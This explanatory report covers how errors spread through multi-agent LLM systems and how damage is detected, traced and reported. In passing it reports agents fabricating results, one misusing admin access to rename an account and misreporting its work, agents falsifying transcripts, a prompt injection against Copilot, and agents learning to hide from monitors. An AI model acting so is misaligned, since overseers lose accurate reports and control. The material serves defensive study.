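A language model scored the differences between runs. Its scores for factual errors agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but its scores for invented content agreed less closely. Yu and colleagues note that this comparison does not validate the earlier scores used for their main prediction results.

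### Errors that agents made on their own

Planted errors allow clean comparisons, but researchers choose what to plant and where. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead studied 95 runs that had failed without any planted error. The runs came from two public collections and covered six multi-agent systems, mostly answering questions or writing programs. For each run, the team looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

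The fault appeared early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger collection. Before the failure became visible, the run reused the wrong information a median of five times, for instance when one agent sent a false belief to another. About 42% of the faults were bad decisions by agents that had enough information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place. In ten runs, the agent managing a group passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the other agents never received the real question.

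The agents often had what they needed to notice the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

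An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept relying on the wrong information, so the same problem came back in another form. Restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated the fault after being restored.

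All 95 runs had failed, so the sample excludes any in which agents noticed a contradiction, corrected themselves and finished the job. The results describe what goes wrong when correction fails, but they can't show how often it fails.

The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people would agree with them. They did compare the model's labels for the decisive mistake with existing human labels in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 52. Where they differed, the model's choice was usually earlier, as one would expect from a search for the origin of an error.

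A text search of 58 runs of one system, which did not depend on these labels, found 25 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A downstream system that received this answer would have had no sign that the work had stopped. In 21 of these 25 runs, the human labels blamed an agent other than the coordinating one.

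### A warning that stops nothing

In the spread model, $d$ is the chance that a check stops an error, not just notices it. Xie and colleagues tested the difference with software that splits each message into claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks the false ones. The strictest version kept the false claim out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. When they kept the checking but removed the blocking, the success rate was 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no protection.

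Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them worked in 32% of runs on average. This is consistent with the failed runs, where agents rarely used contrary evidence they already had. The strict version needed about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) per usable result as self-review. Another version needed about 1.7 times as many and succeeded in 89% of runs.

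All these figures come from tests with a planted claim, in which the software could compare new claims with a reference collection the researchers had prepared. A deleted customer is harder to catch this way because there may be no false sentence to compare.

### When later agents correct earlier ones

Errors do not always grow along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The errors in the main experiment arose naturally. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score how far the claims lacked factual support.

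In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. About 55% of the claims tracked from one agent to the next were corrected or weakened, and only 7% became worse. If chains generally behaved this way, a small error would usually fade before it did much harm.

However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In about 15% of cases, the next agent deleted the claim or wrongly corrected something true, so part of the improvement may come from later agents making fewer claims. This would be a serious drawback for incident reports, because a later agent could remove an accurate warning along with the errors.

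The order of the models makes the improvement harder to interpret. GPT-5.3's published average matches the average for all first agents to several decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for all third agents. It seems that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the three-agent chains. LLaMA-3-70B may simply make fewer unsupported claims, whether or not it reads another model's answer. Changing the order of the models, or using the same model in every position, would show whether the improvement comes from the choice of model or from reading earlier answers.

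Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for agents both spreading and correcting errors. They planted no errors, and they count an agent as wrong if its final answer doesn't match the correct one. After a run of four agents ends, the researchers' program estimates the risk that each agent was wrong and passes this estimate along the path the messages took. The agents never see the estimates.

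For every message, the program estimates how the exchange affects the receiver's risk in two cases, one where the sender was right and one where the sender was wrong. It then weights the two effects by the sender's risk. If the sender has a 25% chance of being wrong, the wrong-sender effect gets a quarter of the weight. That effect can be negative, which represents a receiver that caught the mistake. An older method, included for comparison, assumes that a riskier sender can never make the receiver less risky.

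In tests on small Qwen3 models with maths, medical and web questions, the program improved AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a version that looked only at the receiver. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In one-way chains, passing the estimates through several agents raised the average AUROC by 0.024, from 0.631 to 0.655.

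So in these tests, an agent's history carried only a little information about whether its answer was right. With the smallest model, the estimates for medical questions were close to guessing. The program also needs the receiver's finished answer, so it could delay the next agent but could not stop the receiver from making the mistake. Ganguly and colleagues note that the effects the program learns are statistical associations and may not be causal.

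### Copies that fail alike

Many agents can fail together even if no error passes between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes three problems that can look similar from outside. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error spreads through the network. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

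Anthropic saw strong signs that copies of one model behave alike. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several in different runs gave their first story the same title. When a group of agents could build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

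Identical names do little harm, but the same tendency can defeat a system of checks. Suppose five reviewers each catch half of all errors. If they are independent, about 3% of errors get past all five. If they are copies that catch and miss exactly the same errors, half get past all five, which is no better than using one reviewer.

Similarity between readers also affects how contamination spreads, even when $R$ stays the same. With $k = 3$, $a = 0.8$ and $d = 0.5$, each reader has a 40% chance of contamination. If the readers are independent, all three become contaminated 6.4% of the time. If they always behave alike, this happens 40% of the time. The average is 1.2 contaminated readers in both cases. Because identical readers also escape contamination together more often, a company could go a long time without seeing the problem.

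Agents in real groups will usually be less alike than Anthropic's, because they will have different instructions and histories, and often different models. Anthropic expects these differences to make agents behave less alike, but still thinks that many agents in the same situation will behave more alike than people would. Using different models to do the work and to review it is a sensible precaution, though both can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong database.

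### From false text to real damage

None of these studies of error spread counted damage to a shared system. Wang and colleagues looked for it but found no run that changed a shared or outside system, because their examples came from closed test environments.

Real damage could spread more slowly or more quickly than a false statement. An agent may check more carefully before cancelling an order than before repeating a number. But a single action can also affect many other agents directly, without any of them adopting a false belief. Anthropic saw this when agents had to submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each trying to get its own work done, the agents soon set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. Together, these programs flooded the queue, a side effect that hindered all the agents. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests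 and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Wang and colleagues describe another case, not among their 95 runs, in which an agent changed a shared system. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It used its administrator access to the company chat to rename the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

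The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything outside its own records. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong recipient. Its reports mentioned only the waiting. Resetting the agent would have cleared its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name. Anyone who later looked for Alex Turner in the chat could have written to the wrong account, even without reading the agent's reports.

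## How can damage be found and traced when no one reports it?

Without a report, an operator has to detect the damage and then trace it to its source, and these two tasks need different records. In the customer-table example, the operator could compare the table with yesterday's copy and find that 400 customers had disappeared, but would need the database's log to find out that agent A deleted them. The log alone would show that agent A deleted 1,000 rows, without showing that 400 of those deletions were mistakes.

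### Gray failure

Companies that run large cloud services have spent years working on how to detect faults. The simplest monitors wait for a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is still running, and raise an alarm when it stops. This catches crashes, but Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) argue in *Gray Failure* that major cloud outages tend to come from subtler faults. A component in gray failure keeps running and looks healthy to its monitor while the programs that use it have problems. Examples in a summary of the paper, also titled *Gray failure*, include severe slowdowns and randomly lost network packets.

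The key feature of these failures is differential observability: a component's monitor and its users have different information about it. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that works perfectly when its monitor tests it from inside the data centre, while customers have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall. The monitor's readings are accurate, but it takes them from the wrong place. In the 2003 blackout, by contrast, the alarm software itself had stopped. Seven years after the original paper, Li and Huang were still presenting case studies from Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *Gray Failure* (2024).

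### Turning users into observers

A program that calls a failing component usually gets some sign of the failure, such as an error message or a missing reply. It then typically records the problem in its own log and tries again. Conference slides from USENIX (2024) show a typical piece of code in which one copy of a service cannot synchronise with the lead copy, so it logs a warning and closes the connection. The programmer had good reason to handle the error but less reason to report it to anyone else.

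*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents Panorama, a system that adds the missing reports automatically. Its tool searches a program's code for places where the program handles another component's errors, and inserts an instruction at each one to send the error to a shared failure-detection service. This makes every program that uses a component an observer of it, without otherwise changing how the program handles errors.

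The team reproduced 15 gray failures from real systems. Panorama detected all of them in less than 7 seconds, while existing detectors found only one in under 300 seconds. Because the team chose failures it already knew about, the result doesn't show what share of unfamiliar failures Panorama would catch.

The same design could work for agents. The scaffolding around an agent could automatically forward any error the agent receives from another system, whether or not the model reports it. This would help with damage that produces errors, but agent A's deletions produce none. Agent B requests the customer table and receives 9,000 valid rows. Only the 400 customers experience the failure, and they experience it only as a renewal notice that doesn't arrive.

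### Checking the data itself

A program has to examine the data to catch damage like this, as the separate checking program did in the 160-run study of browser agents. A state check can compare data before and after a job, test a condition set in advance, or look for changes outside the task's scope. The examples below show how several such checks would work on the customer table, assuming last year's renewals came to $940,000.

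| Check after A finishes | Result | Catches the 400 deletions? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | None left | No |
| Confirm that A changed only the customer table | No other table changed | No |
| Compare the number of rows with a target of 9,400 | 9,000 rows | Yes, but does not identify the customers |
| Compare customer numbers before and after | 400 numbers missing | Yes, and identifies the customers |
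| Compare B's forecast with last year's renewals | About 4% lower | Only if the alarm is set for small changes |

The target of 9,400 works as a check only if someone other than A sets it. A's loose rule counted 1,000 duplicates in the table, so A would have set a target of 9,000 and passed its own test. A row count can also miss wrong deletions when new rows offset them. If 400 new customers joined during the job, the table would again have 9,400 rows.

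Comparing customer numbers avoids both problems, but it works only if each duplicate has the same number as the original. If the duplicates had their own numbers, the comparison would list 1,000 missing numbers, and someone would still have to work out which 400 deletions were wrong. The comparison also picks up every other change made in the meantime, including customers who cancelled.

The scope check in the table fails because A was allowed to delete customers' rows. A narrower rule would work better: the database could refuse to delete a row unless another row with the same customer number remained. This would prevent the damage as well as detect it. A check on which database tables changed would still catch other mistakes, such as the variation in which A moves the 400 rows to another table.

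An agent in the simulated software company renamed a user account during a task that required it to copy some code and start a server. Wang and colleagues note that editing the list of users was outside the agent's authority. A program that compared the user list before and after the task would have found the change without reading any of the agent's reports.

On very large databases a full comparison may be too slow, but a sample can still detect widespread damage. Suppose a program picks 100 customers at random from yesterday's copy and looks for them in today's table. If 400 of 9,400 are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

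$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{400}{9400}\right)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

If only four customers were missing, the chance would be about 4%, so sampling is a poor way to find small amounts of serious damage.

### Choosing what to check

A check can also test the wrong property. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, which created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file then treated its existence as proof that the list was real.

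The agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Counting the contacts in the file would have shown that it had none, whereas checking only that the file existed would have found nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their creator and the evidence behind them. A label showing that an agent had made this file on request, without a source, would have given the other agents a reason to doubt it.

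Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in 44 of the 95 failed runs described in the previous section, where a verifier approved something it should have rejected. The original fault was a bad decision in 16 of these runs, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier has to look for a fact's source to catch a fabrication, and go back to the user's original request to catch a garbled handover. A second verifier that only rereads the final answer would probably miss both.

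The same study estimates which checks could have reached the fault in each run:

- an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored: 74% of runs
- a written agreement at the start about the task's goal and limits: 67%
- rechecking the agents' beliefs against the environment: 43%
- recording the source of each stored fact: 38%.

These figures are a language model's judgements about which checks might have worked. Nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place, so the figures are useful for deciding what to test first but don't show how much damage any check would prevent.

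### How a trace follows a task

Once an operator finds damage, a trace can help identify its source. Each system in the chain adds its own entry and passes an identifier to the next system. Suppose a scheduling program starts agent A's job:

1. The scheduler generates a random trace ID, such as 7f3a, and labels its own step 01. (Real IDs are much longer, so two tasks are very unlikely to get the same one.)
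2. It puts both labels in the header of its message to A. A header holds technical information that travels with a message but is separate from its contents.
3. A's scaffolding records A's work as step 02 of trace 7f3a and lists step 01 as its parent.
4. A sends the delete command to the database with the labels 7f3a and 02. The database records the deletion as step 03, with step 02 as its parent.

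An investigator can later collect every entry marked 7f3a and follow the parent labels from the deletion back to the scheduler. Without these labels, the investigator would have to match entries by time, which is difficult when hundreds of agents use the same database.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source framework for recording what software does, supports this kind of tracing. In a blog post, Cisco describes how AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project, has extended it to messages between agents. The software records a step whenever one agent sends another a message. It also puts a session ID in the header so later systems can link their work to the same session. Cisco lists size limits, added delay and the security of the session ID as possible problems.

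OpenTelemetry has also published conventions for recording the work of AI agents, though they were still officially in development in late 2025. They define separate steps for creating an agent, running it and using a tool, and standard fields for the agent's name and ID, the model, the conversation, the tool and the number of tokens used. Recording prompts or tool inputs and outputs is optional because they may contain private information. An investigator with only the default fields might therefore know that A used the database tool at 2:14 p.m., but not which rows it deleted. No standard field records whether a change was part of the task.

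A trace can also break where systems depend on each other through shared state. For example, agent B reads the customer table an hour after agent A finishes, in a separate job with its own trace ID. A never sent B a message, so no header carried A's trace ID to B. The company could store in each row the ID of the last job that changed it, but that ID would be lost if the row were deleted. To cover deletions, the database would need a separate record of them, or a version number for the whole table that B copies into its own trace.

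The version number would also help with repairs. If B records that it used version 52 of the table, and agent C records that it used B's forecast, an operator who learns that version 52 was wrong can find the forecast, the budget and the cancelled support hours that depended on it. Reid and colleagues recommend a related technique called taint tracing, in which each piece of data is labeled with its origin and every system that uses the data passes on the label. Labels on individual rows would not be enough here, because the 9,000 rows that B read were all correct.

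### What agent IDs add

A trace shows how the steps connect, but an investigator also needs to know which agent took each step and who is responsible for it. An agent ID links an action to an agent and its owner. Reid and colleagues argue that each running copy of an agent should have its own ID, since several copies may use the same model and instructions. Each ID should also lead to a named person or team.

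Companies often lose track of which agent did what because they let several agents share one account. If the database log shows that "service-account" deleted 1,000 rows, there may still be 50 agents to check. When an agent works for several people and nobody records who requested each task, the company also can't trace an action to the person who requested it. Reid and colleagues think existing standards are mature enough to solve both problems within one company.

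The ID must come from something the agent cannot easily change, such as the credential it uses to log in. If agents enter their own names, they can easily give false ones. One agent involved in the Hugging Face attack used another agent's name by accident.

IDs and traces each supply information the other lacks. Suppose agent E isn't allowed to delete customer records, so it asks agent A to do it, and A complies. Security researchers call A a confused deputy. The database log correctly records that A deleted the records, but only the trace shows that the request came from E. Without reliable IDs, the trace would show the chain of requests but might identify the wrong agents.

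### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

When Agent A deletes something from a database, A's scaffolding can record the command that A sent, and the database can record the command that it carried out. The database's record is usually stronger evidence because A cannot normally edit it. It also includes every command that arrived, whether or not A reported it.

In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified command results in their transcripts, but Hugging Face could still investigate the break-in using evidence from its own systems.

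A receiving system's log is also incomplete. The customer database would record A's deletions but not the rule A used to choose the rows, so an investigator also needs A's transcript. Comparing the two could expose a false transcript, since any command in the database's log should also appear in the transcript. But an agent with administrator control of the receiving system could alter both. OpenAI's agents had gained such control of one server by late June. A safer design immediately copies each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

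Engineers can also make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes are detectable. One method is to calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the contents of each entry and store it in the next entry. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint. Whoever controls the whole log could hide an edit by recalculating all the fingerprints, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest one.

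When several organisations contribute to a log, each can also sign its own part with a cryptographic key. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature shows that the organisation stands by the record but does not prove that the recorded action happened. Signatures and fingerprints also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

### Dividing the blame for a joint side effect

Even a complete and accurate log may not show that any single agent caused the damage. In the warehouse example from the first section, each robot is harmless alone, but together they block a corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, estimates how much less damage there would have been if one robot had acted differently while the others acted as they did.

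Rustagi and Saisubramanian begin by letting each robot plan its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the side effects of the combined plans, and RECON divides the penalty among the robots. Finally, the robots plan again, still giving priority to their tasks but now trying to reduce their own penalties too. Robot $i$'s share is

$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^* + \epsilon + R - R_i^{\min}\right)$$

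where $R$ is the current penalty and $R^*$ is the largest possible one. $R_i^{\min}$ is the lowest penalty that would have been possible if only robot $i$ had changed what it did. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 are carrying large shelves that together block the corridor, which incurs the maximum penalty of 10. If either had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been zero. Robot 3 is in the same area, but nothing it could carry would change the penalty. If we ignore $\epsilon$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 10 - 0) = 10$, and $b_3$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 10 - 10) = 5$. The robots' shares of the penalty are therefore 4, 4 and 2.

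RECON changes only things that a robot controls and that affect the damage, such as the size of its shelf. If it also varied the robots' positions, it could assign blame for differences that have nothing to do with the blockage. RECON also needs less computation than methods based on the Shapley value, which consider every combination of agents and quickly become impractical as the number of agents grows.

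However, the formula gives robot 3 a fifth of the blame for something it could not have prevented. Twenty such bystanders would together receive five-sixths of the penalty. This may do little harm in training, where a robot mainly needs to learn which of its choices would lower the penalty, but it would be a serious problem if a company used the shares to decide who should pay for the damage.

Changing one robot at a time can also hide the real causes. If three robots carry large shelves and any two would block the corridor, changing one leaves it blocked. $R_i^{\min}$ is then 10 for every robot, and all three receive the same share as a bystander.

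The monitor must also start with a model of the side effect and its penalty. RECON can divide the blame for a blocked corridor once someone has identified blocked corridors as harmful, but it can't discover an unfamiliar kind of damage. It would probably assign equal blame to the two agents that each deleted the other's backup copy, since the record would have survived if either agent had left the other's copy alone. But it could do this only after someone noticed that the record was gone.

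### How accurately can software name the agent at fault?

Investigators usually have no formula for the damage, only a long record of what the agents did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure from such records. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

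The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but no method found the right step more than 14.2% of the time. Some did worse than random guessing. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) later reported much better results by having the model propose a corrected action and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in about 47% of the runs with automatically assembled teams of agents and 29% of those with a hand-designed team. Newer models may do better, but a method that is wrong this often should be used to suggest where a person might look first rather than to assign blame.

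The benchmark also makes accuracy hard to judge. It includes the 25 runs from the previous section that ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. Wang and colleagues warn that a method could score well on these runs by learning to attribute an error at the model's provider to the web-browsing agent.

The labels also help with only one of the questions an investigator might have. When Wang and colleagues traced a failure to a point before the step labelled decisive, an early plan or list of facts usually already contained the false assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. An operator may need to find the decisive step to prevent the next failure, but needs the earlier one to remove false information from memory.

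In some cases, there may be no single agent to blame for the harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish runs with incomplete records, runs where the decisive step is hard to identify, and runs where harm arises from many reasonable actions. Better logs and methods can help with the first two. In the third, the group's behaviour causes the harm, so naming one agent would be misleading.

### Volume, privacy and late effects

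Detailed records are expensive, as regulators found with the Consolidated Audit Trail, and somebody also has to read them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read them. Collecting the data can be less of a burden. In *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019), 100 monitors that took measurements every 30 seconds reduced a storage system's peak throughput by only 2.42%. The monitoring system also identified the likely cause of 95.8% of problems, but it only had to distinguish overloaded components from broken ones.

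Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much work each reviewer handles and slowing the agents down when the work exceeds that limit. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse could go through automatic checks, while people review the rest. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the actions awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers catch. A company can use that count to directly measure whether its reviewers are reading carefully, which it can't do with the number of approvals.

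Privacy limits what a company can keep. A trace that includes prompts and tool results may contain customers' names, addresses and payment details, and a copy of yesterday's customer table certainly does. The company could give agents placeholders instead of personal details and have separate software insert the real values, so that logs of the agents' work contain mostly placeholders. For the before-and-after comparison, it could store coded versions of the customer numbers, since it only needs to detect that one has disappeared.

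Some damage appears after the check has finished, as when an agent leaves a door open and the wind later knocks over a vase. Repeating the check would help, but the operator must decide how long to keep checking and how long to keep the evidence. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and calculates renewals once a year, the record of A's deletions could be gone months before a customer complains.

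Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. If a company trains agents to get good scores from the software that reads their messages, the agents may learn to hide what the software looks for. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping those scores out of training.

### Tracing across organisations

So far one company has controlled the agents, the database and the logs. Reid and colleagues compare this situation with one in which several organisations agree on common rules and another in which agents meet on the open internet with no shared authority.

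| Setting | What an organisation can see | Where tracing tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | Everything its agents do, if it keeps the right logs | Agents share accounts, or their activity exceeds what people can review |
| Several cooperating operators | Its own agents, plus whatever the others agree to share | Organisations use separate IDs and logs that don't connect |
| Open internet | Its own agents and the requests that reach its systems | Agents have no verifiable owner or can return under new names |

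A company can move out of the first row without realising it. Its customer-service agent may seem to deal only with people, but some customers may be using agents of their own. The company then has full records for its own side of the conversation and almost none for the other.

When several companies run the agents, each company's log normally covers only its own systems. To connect the logs, the companies need IDs that they can all check and a shared log that none of them can secretly alter. They also need some way to detect patterns across the whole group. For example, each company's agents might send a reasonable number of requests to a shared service but together overload it.

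Even perfectly connected logs may not show that two agents understood a message differently. Reid and colleagues describe an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both companies' logs show the same order and no error. Investigators could find the problem more easily if each agent also recorded how it interpreted the message, which Reid and colleagues recommend for agents within one company.

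On the open internet, nobody can require every agent to have an ID. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but no one does the same for agents that people run on their own computers. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. An owner with many agents can make one agent's work look like the independent actions of several, or abandon an agent's identity after the agent causes damage.

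Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for checking IDs already exist, but that no widely trusted organisation issues IDs to agents. They compare this with the early days of secure web connections, which became almost universal after the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. It is uncertain whether the same approach would work for agents, because a website's certificate only has to show who controls the site's address, while an agent's ID would also have to lead to someone responsible for what the agent does.

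Reid and colleagues based their framework on published research and conversations with companies, and they did not test how well the proposed controls work together. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even internally, so much of the advice about cooperating operators and the open internet concerns problems that few organisations have yet had to investigate. For now, a company whose data changes after a visit from an unknown agent can compare the data with an earlier copy and keep its own log of the requests, which may be enough to repair the damage even if it never learns who sent the agent.

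## What should an incident report tell another system, and when should it be believed?

By the time someone discovers damage in shared data, other systems may already be using that data. In the customer-table example, a check could find the 400 missing customers while agent B was still working out renewals from the remaining rows. An incident report, a structured account of an incident or near miss, could stop B before it passed the error on. The report would have to include the information B needs to correct its work, and B would need some reason to believe it.

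### Agents as reporters

A company that deploys an agent often cannot see what the agent does to other people's systems. If its agent passes a malicious prompt to an agent at another company, the first company can monitor its own agent perfectly and still learn nothing about the effect on the second. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore propose that agents file reports about incidents they cause or witness. They define an incident as any event that could result in harm, so near misses count. Their proposal has three parts:

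- tools and procedures for collecting information about an incident and filing a report
- filters that pick out the informative reports and hold back floods of spurious ones
- methods of analysing and responding to reports that still work when there are a great many.

Such reports could be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers. These agents interact with the outside world without a company in between, so the systems they deal with may be the only ones able to detect harm.

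Chan and colleagues also describe several weaknesses. A system harmed by an anonymous agent may have little information to help an investigator. Attackers could file false reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and agents are becoming better at writing convincing ones. Existing reporting programmes accept reports only from people, and governments and companies are not yet committed to acting on what the public databases collect. The proposal is a research agenda, and no one has yet tested whether agents would file useful reports under it.

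Chan and colleagues mainly want reports to help developers and regulators improve their safety practices. They treat warnings between agents separately, as one use of a shared communication system, and give the example of an agent broadcasting that it has found a security flaw. A developer needs a report to explain why the incident happened, while agent B needs it to identify which data to stop using.

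### What an investigator needs

For the first kind of reader, Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in the report itself and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Redacted logs, or extracts that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
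| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training details and a history of changes; in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| The tools | Name, version, permitted actions, and the data and services they give access to | What the agent did with each tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem. Public notices describe what could happen, but not why Copilot followed the instructions. To find out, investigators would need the text of the email, the prompts that Copilot's software built from it, the model's recorded reasoning and the history of changes to its defences.

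This material may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. An early report is useful even when its sender understands little about the cause, because it gives the developer a reason to keep the logs.

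Agent B could do little with most of this. The model version and the random seed would not help it correct a forecast. Machines in other fields already exchange reports closer to what B needs.

### Hazard warnings between vehicles

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has defined a message that vehicles and roadside equipment can use to warn each other. Under ETSI's *Decentralized Environmental Notification Service* (2024), a car that detects black ice can broadcast the type of hazard, its position, when it was detected and how long the warning should last. The message, called a DENM, goes to all receivers in a chosen area, so the sender does not need to identify them. Other vehicles can forward it. A receiving car's software discards invalid messages and may warn the driver if the hazard is relevant to the car's route.

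Each new warning has its own identifier, which later messages can refer to. The original sender can issue an update when the details change, or a cancellation when the hazard is over. If the sender has driven away and another car finds that the ice has melted, that car can send a negation. ETSI requires senders to support new warnings and updates, but leaves cancellations and negations optional.

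Reports between agents would need similar follow-ups. A warning about the customer table becomes misleading once someone restores the missing rows, and an agent that isn't notified of the repair might keep rejecting good data. An expiry time would provide some protection if the sender stopped running before it could cancel the warning.

Some cars on European roads, including the eighth-generation Volkswagen Golf, exchange warnings of this kind. It is hard to measure how often the warnings prevent accidents, because there is no accident to record when a driver brakes in time.

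### Vehicles that report false messages

A car may also receive a warning that seems false. ETSI (2026) specifies how the car can report it to a misbehaviour authority, a central body that collects reports from many vehicles. Misbehaviour includes both deliberate lies and messages from faulty equipment.

Suppose a car receives a message reporting a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead, but its sensors show an empty road. The car can sign and encrypt a report and send it to the authority when it next has a connection. The report must include the original message and identify the check that the message failed. For this kind of check, the report may also have to include sensor readings. The authority can then examine the evidence instead of relying on the car's conclusion. A message can also fail a check because it contains impossible values or conflicts with a local map, the sender's earlier messages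 or messages from other vehicles.

The authority compares reports and decides how to respond. For example, it may have the sender's certificate revoked so that other vehicles no longer trust the sender's messages. The reporting car does not wait for a decision. It must avoid repeating information about the same event, because the reports share a communication channel with other traffic.

An ETSI study (2020) also considered broadcasting misbehaviour reports to neighbouring vehicles, but the 2026 standard covers only reports to the authority. This gives the authority time to weigh the evidence before anyone acts on an accusation, but in the meantime other cars near the false warning must rely on their own checks.

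There is little evidence that vehicles use these reports at scale. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines another format for them, and ETSI's *ITS Misbehaviour Reporting; Interoperability tests specification* (2023) covers tests of whether different systems can exchange them. But according to ETSI, the European certificate policy for connected vehicles leaves its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release.

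### Reports between mail systems

Email has a more established scheme called DMARC. It lets the owner of a domain publish a policy on what mail providers should do with messages that use the domain's name but fail authentication. The owner can also publish an address for reports. Participating providers send that address a summary, usually once a day, of which servers sent mail in the domain's name, how many messages they sent, whether the messages passed the checks, and what the provider did with them.

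These reports give the domain's owner information it could not collect alone. The owner may discover that a criminal is impersonating it, or that providers are rejecting its own newsletter because the mailing service is misconfigured. It can then fix the service, or tighten the policy once all its legitimate mail passes. Only the receiver can see what happened to the message, which is the same problem Chan and colleagues describe for agents.

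DMARC's designers also had to prevent abuse of the reports. Someone could list a stranger's address as the destination for reports and have mail providers flood it. Before a provider sends reports to an address at a different domain, it is therefore supposed to check that the other domain has agreed to receive them. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy in February 2024, which made such policies common, although a domain can publish one without requesting reports.

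### A report for the customer table

Suppose a checking program compares the customer table with the previous version at 4:30 p.m., about two hours after agent A's deletions. Version 51 is the last one before the deletions, and version 52 is the first after them. The program could send this report to every system that had read the table since the deletions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | The customer database's checking program, which the data team runs |
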